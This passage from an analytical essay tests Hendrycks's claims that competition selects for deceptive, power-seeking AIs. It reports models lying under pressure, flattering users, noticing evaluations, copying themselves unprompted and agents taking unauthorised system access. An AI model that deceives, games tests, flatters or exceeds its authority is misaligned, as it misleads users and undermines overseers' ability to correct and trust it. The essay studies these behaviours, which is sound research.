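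Hendrycks could reply that firms switched because they expected to lose customers otherwise, so competition drove the change before any firm had to close. That may be true of some firms, but the survey does not distinguish those that switched out of fear from those that switched to save money.

Profits don't yet show a decisive advantage for adopters. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. This is evidence against displacement, but not strong evidence, because competition can pass the gains to customers. If every supermarket cuts its costs by 5 per cent and lowers its prices to match, none of them earns more, but one that kept its old costs would have to accept lower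 profits or risk losing customers.

Customers' behaviour is a more direct test. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, without a corresponding rise in downloads. Developers who write far more code without attracting more users have not taken users from competitors.

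The advantage also seems to vary a lot between companies. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by about 46 per cent at a company they regard as close to a best case. Adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in software projects begun in 2022 or later, but by only about 12 per cent in older ones, and that smaller increase could have been chance. A bank that runs on decades-old software might therefore lose little by waiting a few years. The company in the study increased its spending on Claude Code from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

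These results count against a strong version of the claim, in which companies that resist soon disappear. They don't settle the version without a date. Almost nothing could have counted against the claim about countries by 2026, because countries rarely collapse within three years of falling behind in a technology.

Even proof that adopters beat non-adopters wouldn't establish Hendrycks's claim that competition removes oversight, because a company can use AI heavily and still have people check the results. Testing that claim would require comparing companies that kept their human checks with equally automated companies that dropped them. Anthropic's figure of 25 per cent more pull requests is slight evidence of an advantage for lighter checks, but the teams that switched had chosen to do so, and the figure doesn't measure sales. The comparison would also need to run for years, because a company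 that stops reviewing its code saves money immediately, while the failure that drives its customers away may come much later.

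## The claim that successful AIs will deceive

People can remove an AI system for bad behaviour only if they notice the behaviour. Hendrycks expects a few AIs in a large population to be able to hide theirs. People won't think these AIs are dangerous and will be less likely to turn them off, so the deceptive trait "will tend to become more common over time".

Hendrycks compares a deceptive AI to a prisoner who behaves well until his release, and to Volkswagen's cars, whose software changed how the engine ran during emissions tests. He also borrows the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's point that societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without getting rid of them, because people with these tendencies restrain themselves when they might get caught. Hendrycks thinks tests could fail to weed out deceptive AIs for the same reason.

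This part of his paper contains three claims, with different hedges:

- Occurrence: AIs will deceive people. The abstract states this without a hedge, as a result of competition, but in the body of the paper natural selection only "might favor" deceptive AIs.
- Test detection: AIs will notice when someone is testing them and behave better. Hendrycks calls it "conceivable" that an AI "could learn to detect when it is being tested", and describes the scenario as speculative.
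- Spread: deceptive AIs will become more common because people remove them less often. The hedge here is "will tend to", and there is no date.

Only the claim about spread is a selection claim.

### Does hiding misbehaviour make it spread?

The mechanism is weaker than it looks, because well-behaved AIs also avoid being turned off. Suppose a market has 100 AI systems, of which 80 behave well, 15 misbehave openly and 5 misbehave in secret. Testers remove all 15 open offenders and one of the secret ones, and developers replace them with copies of randomly chosen survivors. Secret offenders go from a quarter of all offenders to all of them, but their share of the whole market falls slightly, from 5 per cent to about 4.8 per cent.

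If the testers had caught none of the secret offenders, that share would have risen to about 5.9 per cent and then stopped, because there would be no open offenders left to replace. Hiding misbehaviour gives a system an advantage over rivals that misbehave openly, but not over rivals that don't misbehave.

Deception can keep spreading only if it helps an AI gain more users or copies. That could happen if, for example, an assistant that exaggerates its successes looks better to customers than one that admits its failures. As in Hendrycks's disagreement with Cowen, much depends on how often customers notice the exaggeration.

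### Deception by current models

The claim that AIs will deceive people would have failed if testers had found no leading model misleading anyone by the end of 2026. That was very unlikely, because AIs had already deceived people when Hendrycks wrote. He mentions Cicero, an AI that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Cicero cooperated with human players and then betrayed them. OpenAI also reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had pretended to be visually impaired to get a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out.

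*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote, measures how readily models lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it consistently treats as true, then put it in a situation that rewards saying something false. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's earlier answers. Honest mistakes and dodged questions don't count.

xAI's Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of 1,500 scenarios, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent, the lowest rate among the ten models listed. Ren and colleagues later asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether its statements had been true. Its answers matched the researchers' labels 83.6 per cent of the time, which suggests that most of these falsehoods weren't simple confusion.

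But the models were often lying on someone else's instructions. In about a quarter of the scenarios on the benchmark's private test set, the instructions give the model some facts privately and encourage it to tell the user a different story. Other prompts are explicit requests for disinformation. A model that complies is deceptive in the narrow sense if it misleads its user, but Hendrycks's mechanism requires a model that hides its own faults from the people who could turn it off, which MASK doesn't test.

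He was therefore right that AIs would deceive people, but he gets little credit for predicting it.

### Whether models notice tests

No evidence could have refuted the claim that test detection is "conceivable". The stronger claim that leading models would learn to recognise tests could have been shown to be false, but it turned out to be true.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces the first reported case to Claude 3 Opus in 2024. During a task, the model speculated that someone had inserted text as a joke or "to test if I was paying attention". Hendrycks described the possibility in 2023, so he deserves more credit for this than for predicting deception in general.

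Li and colleagues showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses of AI, and asked the models which were tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect detection 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older models.

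Some of this ability may come from tests being easy to spot. Many of the tests were short questions and answers, while the real uses included a larger share of coding sessions, so a model could do fairly well by recognizing exam-style questions. Anthropic's trend over time is also uncertain, because its lowest-scoring model, Haiku 4.5, is a smaller kind of model than Opus 4.6, which scored highest.

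Models sometimes consider whether they are being tested without being asked, though a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests AIs for scheming, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in which it schemed. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. These rates can understate awareness, since a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

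Developers now check for awareness of testing in their system cards, the reports they publish on new models. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) covers it in its alignment assessment. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on a later card, reports that Opus 4.8 voiced this awareness more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos. It adds that another measure suggested the opposite, though Anthropic seemed confident that this measure was wrong. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

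There is less evidence for the rest of the scenario, in which a model passes its tests and then behaves selfishly after release. Li and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers changed how safely models behaved by altering the internal signals that represent being tested. So awareness of a test can distort its results. It could also make a model look less safe than it is, since the model may behave worse than usual if it thinks nothing in the test is real. These experiments don't show models waiting until release to behave selfishly.

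### Whether dishonest models gained users

If deception spreads by selection, dishonest models should gain users faster than honest ones that are otherwise similar. MASK measures dishonesty but has no data on users.

Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard gives each model an honesty score, which is the percentage of scenarios in which it didn't lie. In October 2026 the scores ranged from about 42 to 96. The table compares some earlier and later models from the same developers and includes the leaderboard's margins of error.

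| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking): 82.1 ± 1.3 | Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking): 95.3 ± 2.3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental: 48.7 ± 2.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental: 55.9 ± 3.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (November 2024): 60.1 ± 2.1 | GPT-4.5 Preview: 56.9 ± 4.0 |
| DeepSeek | R1 (January 2025): 57.3 ± 2.6 | R1-0528: 53.0 ± 4.2 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B: 61.4 ± 2.0 | Llama 4 Maverick: 49.7 ± 1.6 |

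Honesty scores rose at Anthropic and Google and fell at Meta, while the other two changes could be noise. Different pairs of models would give different results. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 72, below the older Claude 3 Opus at 79. Evasive answers also count as not lying, so a higher score could mean a model avoids more questions rather than telling the truth more often.

More recent additions don't show a common direction either. Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard gained six models between its September 2025 and October 2026 versions. Four scored above 85 and two scored below 50.

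None of this is evidence about selection, because a difference between a model and its successor belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. To measure selection, we would need to know how many users each model gained or lost.

The usage figures from earlier sections show no consistent link between use and honesty. DeepSeek made the two most requested models in the study of hosted open models, and the DeepSeek models that MASK names scored between 45 and 57. Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95, took nearly two-thirds of the spending on Vercel. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, and the November version of GPT-4o had a middling score of 60. These figures can't settle the claim because they describe companies or products at one moment and don't match a particular version's honesty to its growth.

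Even a matched comparison could mislead us. Ren and colleagues compared 27 models and found that those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more. The rank correlation between computing power and honesty was about −0.6. In a post with the same title as their paper, *The MASK Benchmark*, they say they are confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

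If the correlation is real, powerful models lie more, but they could gain users because they work well. Dishonesty would then spread like the blue logos in the earlier example. A fair test would compare models of similar ability and price.

It would also need to separate the people who choose a model from the people it deceives. A company might prefer a sales assistant that lies to shoppers, but few of us would knowingly choose an assistant that lies to us. Selection could therefore favour dishonest sales assistants and honest personal assistants.

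### Deception from training alone

The main rival explanation is that deception arises while a developer trains a single model, and so doesn't require competing models. The developer rewards answers that a human or automated grader rates highly. If the grader is flawed and can't distinguish a correct answer from a convincing one, both earn the same reward, and the model may learn to be convincing.

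OpenAI's trouble with flattery in April 2025 shows how this can happen. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trained an update of GPT-4o with an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the added reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

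The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some of that is deception in the narrow sense, such as telling someone that a bad plan is brilliant, but a model can fuel anger without saying anything false.

OpenAI had no test for flattery that could block a launch. A few expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, so the company released the update on 24 and 25 April. It began to withdraw it on 28 April. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from those the company wanted, since sycophancy is against OpenAI's own guidelines for its models.

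Training and selection were both involved. Training made the model more flattering than its predecessor before customers could choose between the two versions. OpenAI then selected for the flattering version by releasing it partly because users liked it, and against it a few days later by going back to the earlier one.

The evidence on test detection also fits the rival explanation. Over the course of its training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to mention being tested. Li and colleagues cite research in which training for ability alone led OpenAI's o3 to start reasoning about how it was being evaluated. Ren and colleagues likewise think differences in honesty probably come from how developers design and fine-tune their models.

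Hendrycks can accept much of this, because he warned that training could produce flatterers. He could add that competition affects the rewards, since a company that fears losing users has a strong reason to train its models on what users like. That is plausible, but a company without rivals might also use ratings, because they are cheap and it wants satisfied customers.

One could also call training selection, because it strengthens the responses that earn high rewards and weakens the rest. Under this definition, any behaviour a model learns through rewards would count as evidence of selection, even if only one AI existed. Hendrycks's claim about deceptive AIs outlasting others in a large population would then be unnecessary.

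### How to tell training from selection

Someone with the right data could measure both effects using the Price equation. Suppose two assistants start with half the users each. One misleads its users in 10 per cent of conversations and the other in 30 per cent, so the average is 20 per cent. A year later, the more deceptive assistant has 60 per cent of the users, which raises the average to 22 per cent. Both companies also release new versions that mislead users 5 percentage points more often, which raises the average to 27 per cent. Selection accounts for 2 points of the increase and changes within each product line for 5.

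Two comparisons would help to explain the numbers:

- Models that developers trained in similar ways but never sold. If they deceive people as often as the models on sale, the deception doesn't depend on winning customers.
- Markets where customers can easily check an AI's work and markets where they can't. If deceptive models gain users only where checking is difficult, that would be good evidence for selection. If they gain users equally in both, their popularity probably has another cause.

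The measure of deception would also have to work on models that recognise tests. Otherwise, defenders of the claim could attribute any fall in measured deception to models hiding it better, and no result could count against the claim. Auditors could avoid this by deciding in advance what counts as deception and then checking a random sample of real conversations.

Any such study should include the models that developers withhold or withdraw. If it looked only at models that stayed on the market, it would miss the strongest selection against deception, which happens when a developer refuses to release a deceptive model. The study should count OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows the same kind of selection against a different fault.

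The developer's response also matters. OpenAI removed the flattering version of GPT-4o completely by going back to the earlier one. If a developer instead retrains a deceptive model until it passes the test it failed, the model may have become honest or may have learned to recognise the test, and passing won't show which.

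## The claim that AIs will gain power and become hard to switch off

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it. Hendrycks expects such withdrawals to become harder. His abstract predicts that competition will give rise to AI agents that "gain power". Later he argues from selection, without giving a date, that people will more often switch off the AIs that are easy to switch off, leaving those that are harder to switch off to spread.

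### The routes to power

Hendrycks describes five ways an AI could become hard to remove. The table ranks them by how precisely he states them and leaves out his hypothetical story.

| Route | What Hendrycks claims | How precise is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional attachment | Charming AIs make people dependent, and proposals to destroy them are more likely to cause outrage | Names a trait, a mechanism and a visible reaction |
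| Essential services | People are much more likely to deactivate a simple AI than one that is tightly integrated into daily operations | Makes a clear comparison, but gives no measure of integration |
| Legal rights | "Some individuals" are more likely to protect AIs that seem sentient, or grant them rights | Vague, since individuals can't grant legal rights |
| Persuading overseers | An AI could argue that an easy off-switch makes it less reliable | Says only "could" |
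| Copying itself | Some agents might be able to copy themselves onto other computers | Says only "might" |

The story makes bolder claims. Its agents "will convince their overseers to never deactivate them", work their way into power grids and financial systems, and perhaps obtain rights from governments.

Hendrycks also writes that an AI that doesn't preserve itself is "by definition" less likely to propagate. No observation could contradict a definition, and he gives reasons to doubt this one in his appendix, where he notes that gaining power can reduce fitness and that elephants evolve to be smaller and weaker where they have no predators. Similarly, an assistant that demanded access to its customers' bank accounts might lose those customers to one that didn't. So the claim needs evidence about which AIs benefit from power.

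### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Of the ways Hendrycks says AIs could become hard to switch off, emotional attachment most closely matches a later event. He writes in his appendix that people are more likely to form emotional connections with AIs that are charming, attractive or hilarious, or that imitate dead relatives, and that such AIs are "more likely to cause outrage at suggestions to destroy them". In the main text he adds that people who rely on AIs for their emotional needs "will tend to be resistant to deactivating AIs", even ones that are becoming dangerous in other ways. People had grown attached to chatbots before 2023, so the new evidence is what happened when a company tried to remove a very popular one.

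OpenAI removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that users got no transition period. Users complained so much that by the next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and said the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. Four days later it was available to all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal.

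The second withdrawal came with about two weeks' notice. The table gives the main dates, including those for OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

| Date | What OpenAI did or planned |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Released GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | Removed it from ChatGPT |
| 12 August 2025 | Restored it for all paying users |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced its retirement from ChatGPT |
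| 13 February 2026 | Removed it from ordinary use in ChatGPT |
| 17 February 2026 | Removed the version used in ChatGPT from the API |
| 3 April 2026 | Ended business customers' access through custom assistants |
| 23 October 2026 | Planned to remove the oldest version from the API |
| 14 January 2027 | Plans to remove GPT-4o from the API |

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment and 13 per cent practical dependence, such as a creative business that relied on the model. Around two-thirds expressed neither. Lai also cites a student who told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning over the loss of a "friend of my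 heart".

The protests peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to classify 61,846 posts in 38 languages, collected between August 2025 and March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship. According to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, a petition received more than 20,000 signatures, and some users in China reportedly wrote to OpenAI's investors.

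These people were committed, but there weren't many of them. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, or about one for every 110,000 of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in August 2025. Many others may have been unhappy without posting under the hashtag.

### How well the forecast fits

The events fit Hendrycks's description closely. Users formed attachments to a likeable AI and were outraged when its developer removed it. Its defenders wanted it back despite its known faults. Before the first withdrawal, OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In November 2025, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

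Nothing in these accounts suggests that GPT-4o organised the protests or resisted removal, so on this evidence it wasn't selfish in the narrow sense. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Hendrycks described the same mechanism, which doesn't require intent.

A rival explanation is that people dislike losing a product they have paid for. Coca-Cola brought back its original recipe in 1985 after 79 days of complaints, so customers can get a product restored without the product having gained power. Lai found that many users objected to how OpenAI had taken away their choice, and she considers this a key reason individual complaints became a collective protest. Her data can't show that it caused the protest, but customers could make a complaint like "We paid for model choices" about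 any product.

Habit could explain some of the reaction too. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, so it had far more regular users than the models that disappeared with it. In August, OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the menu for paying users by default, while o3 and GPT-4.1 returned only for those who changed a setting. That may reflect GPT-4o's charm or its popularity. Lai and Wu can't separate the two, because they collected only posts with a hashtag about GPT-4o. A better test would compare reactions when a developer removes two equally familiar models, one warm and one plain, with the same notice.

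### Does the retirement count against the claim?

The withdrawal is consistent with what Hendrycks wrote about attachment. He predicted outrage and resistance, and both happened, but he didn't say in that passage that the resistance would succeed. The protest also delayed the withdrawal by about six months for paying users.

The retirement counts against the stronger idea that attachment makes an AI hard to switch off. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the height of the protests. It removed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the same day, so the model with the petition lasted no longer there than models without a comparable movement. Those models may also have returned because of the same protest, since OpenAI brought them back a few days after it.

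By then, OpenAI had less to lose. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates its popularity among people who could choose it, because free users had lost access in August. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of paying users. Still, most people had moved to newer models during the six-month reprieve. A company can ignore a few thousand protesters much more easily than a large share of its customers, so we can infer little from this retirement about what would happen with a model that half of a company's users loved.

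OpenAI could also limit some of the risk from GPT-4o without removing the model. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model partway through, whichever model the user had picked.

A better argument for Hendrycks is that some of GPT-4o's character may have carried over to later models. OpenAI said that users' feedback about GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. On what Hendrycks calls the information-centered view, a trait can spread even if the system that first had it disappears. If the later models were warmer than they would otherwise have been, the protest preserved part of what people liked about GPT-4o.

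However, many users didn't think OpenAI had succeeded. Wu found that in 28 per cent of the posts that gave a reason, users complained that nothing available was an adequate replacement. OpenAI also let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was, which is closer to domestication than to an AI escaping control. GPT-4o's influence on its successors is transmission, not selection, so it is evidence that a popular trait can persist, but not that charming AIs displaced others.

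### Dependence on essential services

Software's reliance on GPT-4o kept the model available longer than users' attachment to it did. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove the model from the API in January 2027, 11 months after most paying ChatGPT users lost it. The article warns website owners that their plug-ins may be running on GPT-4o mini, which will be removed the same day. So businesses can depend on a model without being attached to it or even knowing they use it.

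This supports Hendrycks's comparison between AIs that are easy to remove and AIs that are part of daily operations. But OpenAI also earns money when developers use the API, and software companies commonly give developers time to adapt, so the delay doesn't show that OpenAI was unable to switch the model off. The version that ChatGPT had used, which many protesters preferred, left the API only four days after it left ChatGPT.

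The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a harder test, because a military customer can't easily stop work while it changes supplier. But the Pentagon said it had moved most of its AI work to other models within months of the ban. That counts against the claim that an AI soon becomes irreplaceable once an important institution adopts it.

But the department replaced one company's AI with other companies' AIs, just as OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and its successors. Neither case shows whether an organisation could go back to working without AI. Hendrycks also worries that it couldn't, because he expects people to lose the skills and knowledge they would need. His claim about essential services could therefore be wrong about every individual model and still be right about AI as a whole. A company could test whether it depends on AI as a whole by switching off all of its AI systems for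 a week and recording which work stopped.

### Rights and preserved models

Hendrycks advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades. He thinks granting them too early would limit people's ability to decide which AIs spread, and would probably lead to a "no-win situation". Because this is advice with a conditional warning, it would be unfair to count the absence of AI rights in 2026 as a failed forecast, especially as he wanted governments to withhold them.

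American states that have passed laws on the question have tended to agree with him. Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, before he wrote the paper, and Utah did so in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from personhood. No government appears to have given an AI a legal right not to be switched off. So far, legislation has moved away from the outcome in his story, although legislators sometimes ban things because they expect others to demand them.

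Developers have gone further than governments, though they have not granted AIs rights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic's reasons included the loss to users who value a particular model, the possibility that models have interests, and the risk that models will behave badly if they face replacement.

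That promise gives a retired model a chance of returning to use, but a model in storage doesn't answer questions, attract customers or produce copies. It therefore has almost no fitness, as this debate defines the term, unless developers imitate it. Preservation could even make models easier to switch off, because a company that can reverse a shutdown has less reason to delay it.

GPT-4o's supporters have made a request with much larger consequences, that OpenAI publish the model's weights as an archive. 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates the proposal to 7 October. It covers only the weights, not the training data or methods, and OpenAI wouldn't have to keep running the model. But once thousands of people had downloaded the weights, OpenAI could never withdraw them. People would then have copied an AI beyond its developer's reach out of emotional attachment,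 without the AI copying itself. OpenAI had not released the weights when the report appeared on 11 October.

### Copying to other machines

An AI that could copy itself would be much harder to switch off, because deleting it from one computer would leave its copies running on others. Hendrycks lists this ability among the harmful features that "some agents might" have. A claim worded that way is almost impossible to prove false, but we can check whether AIs have become better at copying themselves.

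AI models have improved at some of the skills they would need to become hard to switch off, at least in tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that success rates on some of these skills had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. The tests were controlled and simplified, and the institute thought models were still unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to combine many steps without anyone noticing.

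Even a successful copy wouldn't be enough for a self-sustaining population. Each copy must on average leave more than one successor before someone shuts it down. If copying takes k steps, each with a chance q of success, and a copy can make n attempts, the average number of successors is

R = n × qᵏ

Suppose there are five steps and each copy has time for ten attempts. If every step succeeds 60 per cent of the time, R is about 0.8 and the population dies out. At 90 per cent, R is about 5.9 and the population grows rapidly. These numbers are invented, and the institute's 60 per cent is a score on tests, not the chance of completing each step in the real world. But the example shows why such a population could appear quite suddenly after years in which none survived.

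Public reports up to late 2026 don't document any self-sustaining population of AI copies. Millions of copies of AI models exist, including the families on Hugging Face, but people made and paid for them. Whether AIs will become hard to switch off by copying themselves therefore remains open. The test results are evidence that an obstacle to this is getting smaller, though the absence of escaped populations suggests it hadn't disappeared by late 2026.

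### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These incidents support the claim that AIs will sometimes gain power nobody meant to give them. Access to a computer system is a resource, and taking it without permission is selfish in the narrow sense. A 2023 prediction that agents would always respect the limits of their tasks would have been wrong.

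An agent can seize access for a particular task without seeking power in general. If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks and doesn't reliably punish it for exceeding its authority, it may learn to take whatever access helps it finish. This flaw in training can arise without any competition. To find out whether an agent seeks power more broadly, testers could check whether it still acquires access when its task doesn't require any, and whether it tries to keep that access afterwards.

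The incidents also don't show that overreaching agents spread. Such agents would spread only if they gained users or copies because of what they did, or if their developers built later models from them rather than from better-behaved ones. The companies' known responses selected against the behaviour, at least where developers noticed it. Both companies paused some of their work, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over a similar fault.

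Hendrycks could reply that the same boldness may make an agent more useful on ordinary work, so developers keep some of it even while they punish the worst cases. That would be a selection effect, and researchers could test for it as they would for deception, by checking whether agents that misbehave more gain customers faster than equally capable agents that misbehave less.

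## What critics claimed, scored by the same test

Some critics reply to Hendrycks that AI has no reason to seek power because, unlike animals, it didn't evolve. People use this argument to predict how AI will behave, so to be scored it needs a specific outcome and date, just as his claims do.

### LeCun and Andreessen

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argues that AI systems "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection" and so "did not need to evolve a survival instinct". He concludes that "intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it". Boudry quotes these remarks in the essay that accompanies his article with Friederich.

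Boudry and Friederich cite a 2019 piece by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador for this argument. The piece came out four years before Hendrycks's paper, so it can't have been a reply.

None of LeCun's three statements has a date or a measure. The first is about the past, and Hendrycks can accept it because he is worried about the selection that happens once companies compete to sell AIs. The second means only that AI can do without a survival instinct. The third uses "can", so one obedient chatbot is enough to make it true, and it is as hard to refute as Hendrycks's "could". Nothing that happened by the end of 2026 could therefore have refuted the statements, although they are easy to read as a forecast that AI won't try to preserve itself.

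The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a bolder claim in his blog post *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes him calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argued that AI, unlike an animal, is "not a living being" and has no evolutionary past that prepared it for "the battle for the survival of the fittest".

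Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, which is a mistake about what kind of thing something is, like asking how much the number seven weighs. If he is right, no observation could count against him. Even if an AI system killed many people, he could say that it hadn't *decided* to, so this part of his argument is an unfalsifiable framing.

Andreessen also wrote that "AI will not destroy the world", according to SiliconANGLE's *Actually, AI will save the world, not destroy it* (2023). The claim has no deadline, and if it proved false, nobody would be left to score it. It stays open, like Hendrycks's claim that AIs will eventually be fitter than humans, and Andreessen gets no credit for each year that the world survives.

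According to AIwire, Andreessen also claimed that AI is under human control, like any technology. This claim is about the present, so it could have failed. If "under control" means that AI systems do only what their owners authorise, it was wrong by July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If it means that people can stop a system once they notice a problem, it has held so far.

### Lacking a drive and acting as if one had it

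The claim that AI has no survival instinct is different from the claim that AI won't act as if it had one. Suppose a company tells a coding agent to finish a job by Friday, and the agent copies itself to a second computer because the first is about to restart. An administrator who wants to switch the agent off has the same problem whether or not it fears being switched off.

LeCun and Andreessen's argument supports only the claim about instincts. It rules out drives that come from an evolutionary past, but behaviour can also come from a flaw in training or from instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is the idea that staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system may do both regardless of its history. Boudry and Friederich leave instrumental convergence aside because it doesn't depend on natural selection.

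The claim about behaviour fails if AIs copy themselves or take resources when nobody has asked them to, and they have done both. The evidence includes the break-ins of 2026 and two studies cited in *Reply to Boudry*, by two biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026). In one study, AI systems copied themselves "without explicit prompting". In the other, they exploited weaknesses in other computers to do so. Anyone who predicted that AI would never behave this way was wrong. LeCun and Andreessen didn't predict that in the passages quoted here, so they shouldn't be marked wrong for it, but their argument shouldn't reassure anyone about how AIs will behave either.

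Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, defends the claim about drives in more detail. In biology, he writes, deception means sending false information that helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. It doesn't require conscious intent. A moth with false markings on its wings has no idea what it is doing, but its genes spread if the trick works. Boudry thinks a language model is different, because "nothing about its future propagation depends on how successfully it 'deceives' anyone". He therefore accepts only that some models appear to deceive, much as a chatbot can appear to be in love.

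This claim is better than Andreessen's because we can check whether a model's spread depends on how well it misleads people. It did in at least one case. OpenAI released a flattering update to GPT-4o partly because the users who tried it liked it, and withdrew it once the flattery became obvious. If the flattery had been less noticeable, the update would probably have lasted longer.

The claim also conflicts with Boudry's earlier *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which argues that deception seems to reduce a model's fitness because companies retrain deceptive models. If getting caught harms a model's prospects, then deceiving people successfully must improve those prospects. Boudry could correctly reply that a few product launches are nothing like the millions of rounds of selection that shaped the moth, but then the disagreement is about how much selection there has been, not whether models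 have anything at stake.

### The domestication argument

LeCun's argument is not reassuring if AIs undergo selection from now on. Boudry and Friederich reply that what matters is who does the selecting. They posted their preprint in September 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's release, and published the article in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. Their argument is therefore a later reply to Hendrycks, not a forecast from 2023.

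Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think AI easily meets this definition. GPT-4 didn't compete in the wild and produce GPT-5 by making slightly altered copies of itself. Some developers do use genetic algorithms, which generate many variants of a program and keep the best, but people still decide when to start, change or stop the process.

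Whoever controls reproduction can select against unwanted traits. People often kill dogs that attack humans, or don't let them breed. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try to weed out AIs that show signs of selfishness, deceitfulness or a hunger for dominance, which would put such AIs at a reproductive disadvantage, other things being equal. They quote a similar forecast from 2015 by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, that systems with "even a slight edge in serving us better" would multiply.

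The critics don't think competition between companies changes this. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish dangerous airlines. For example, the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some of its early critics had expected competition to erode safety standards.

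Boudry and Friederich accept that AI, unlike aircraft and reactors, has so many uses that regulators can't list everything that might go wrong, and that even its developers don't understand its inner workings. But they argue that a system with many uses will face many different tests, and that breeders succeeded for millennia without understanding genetics.

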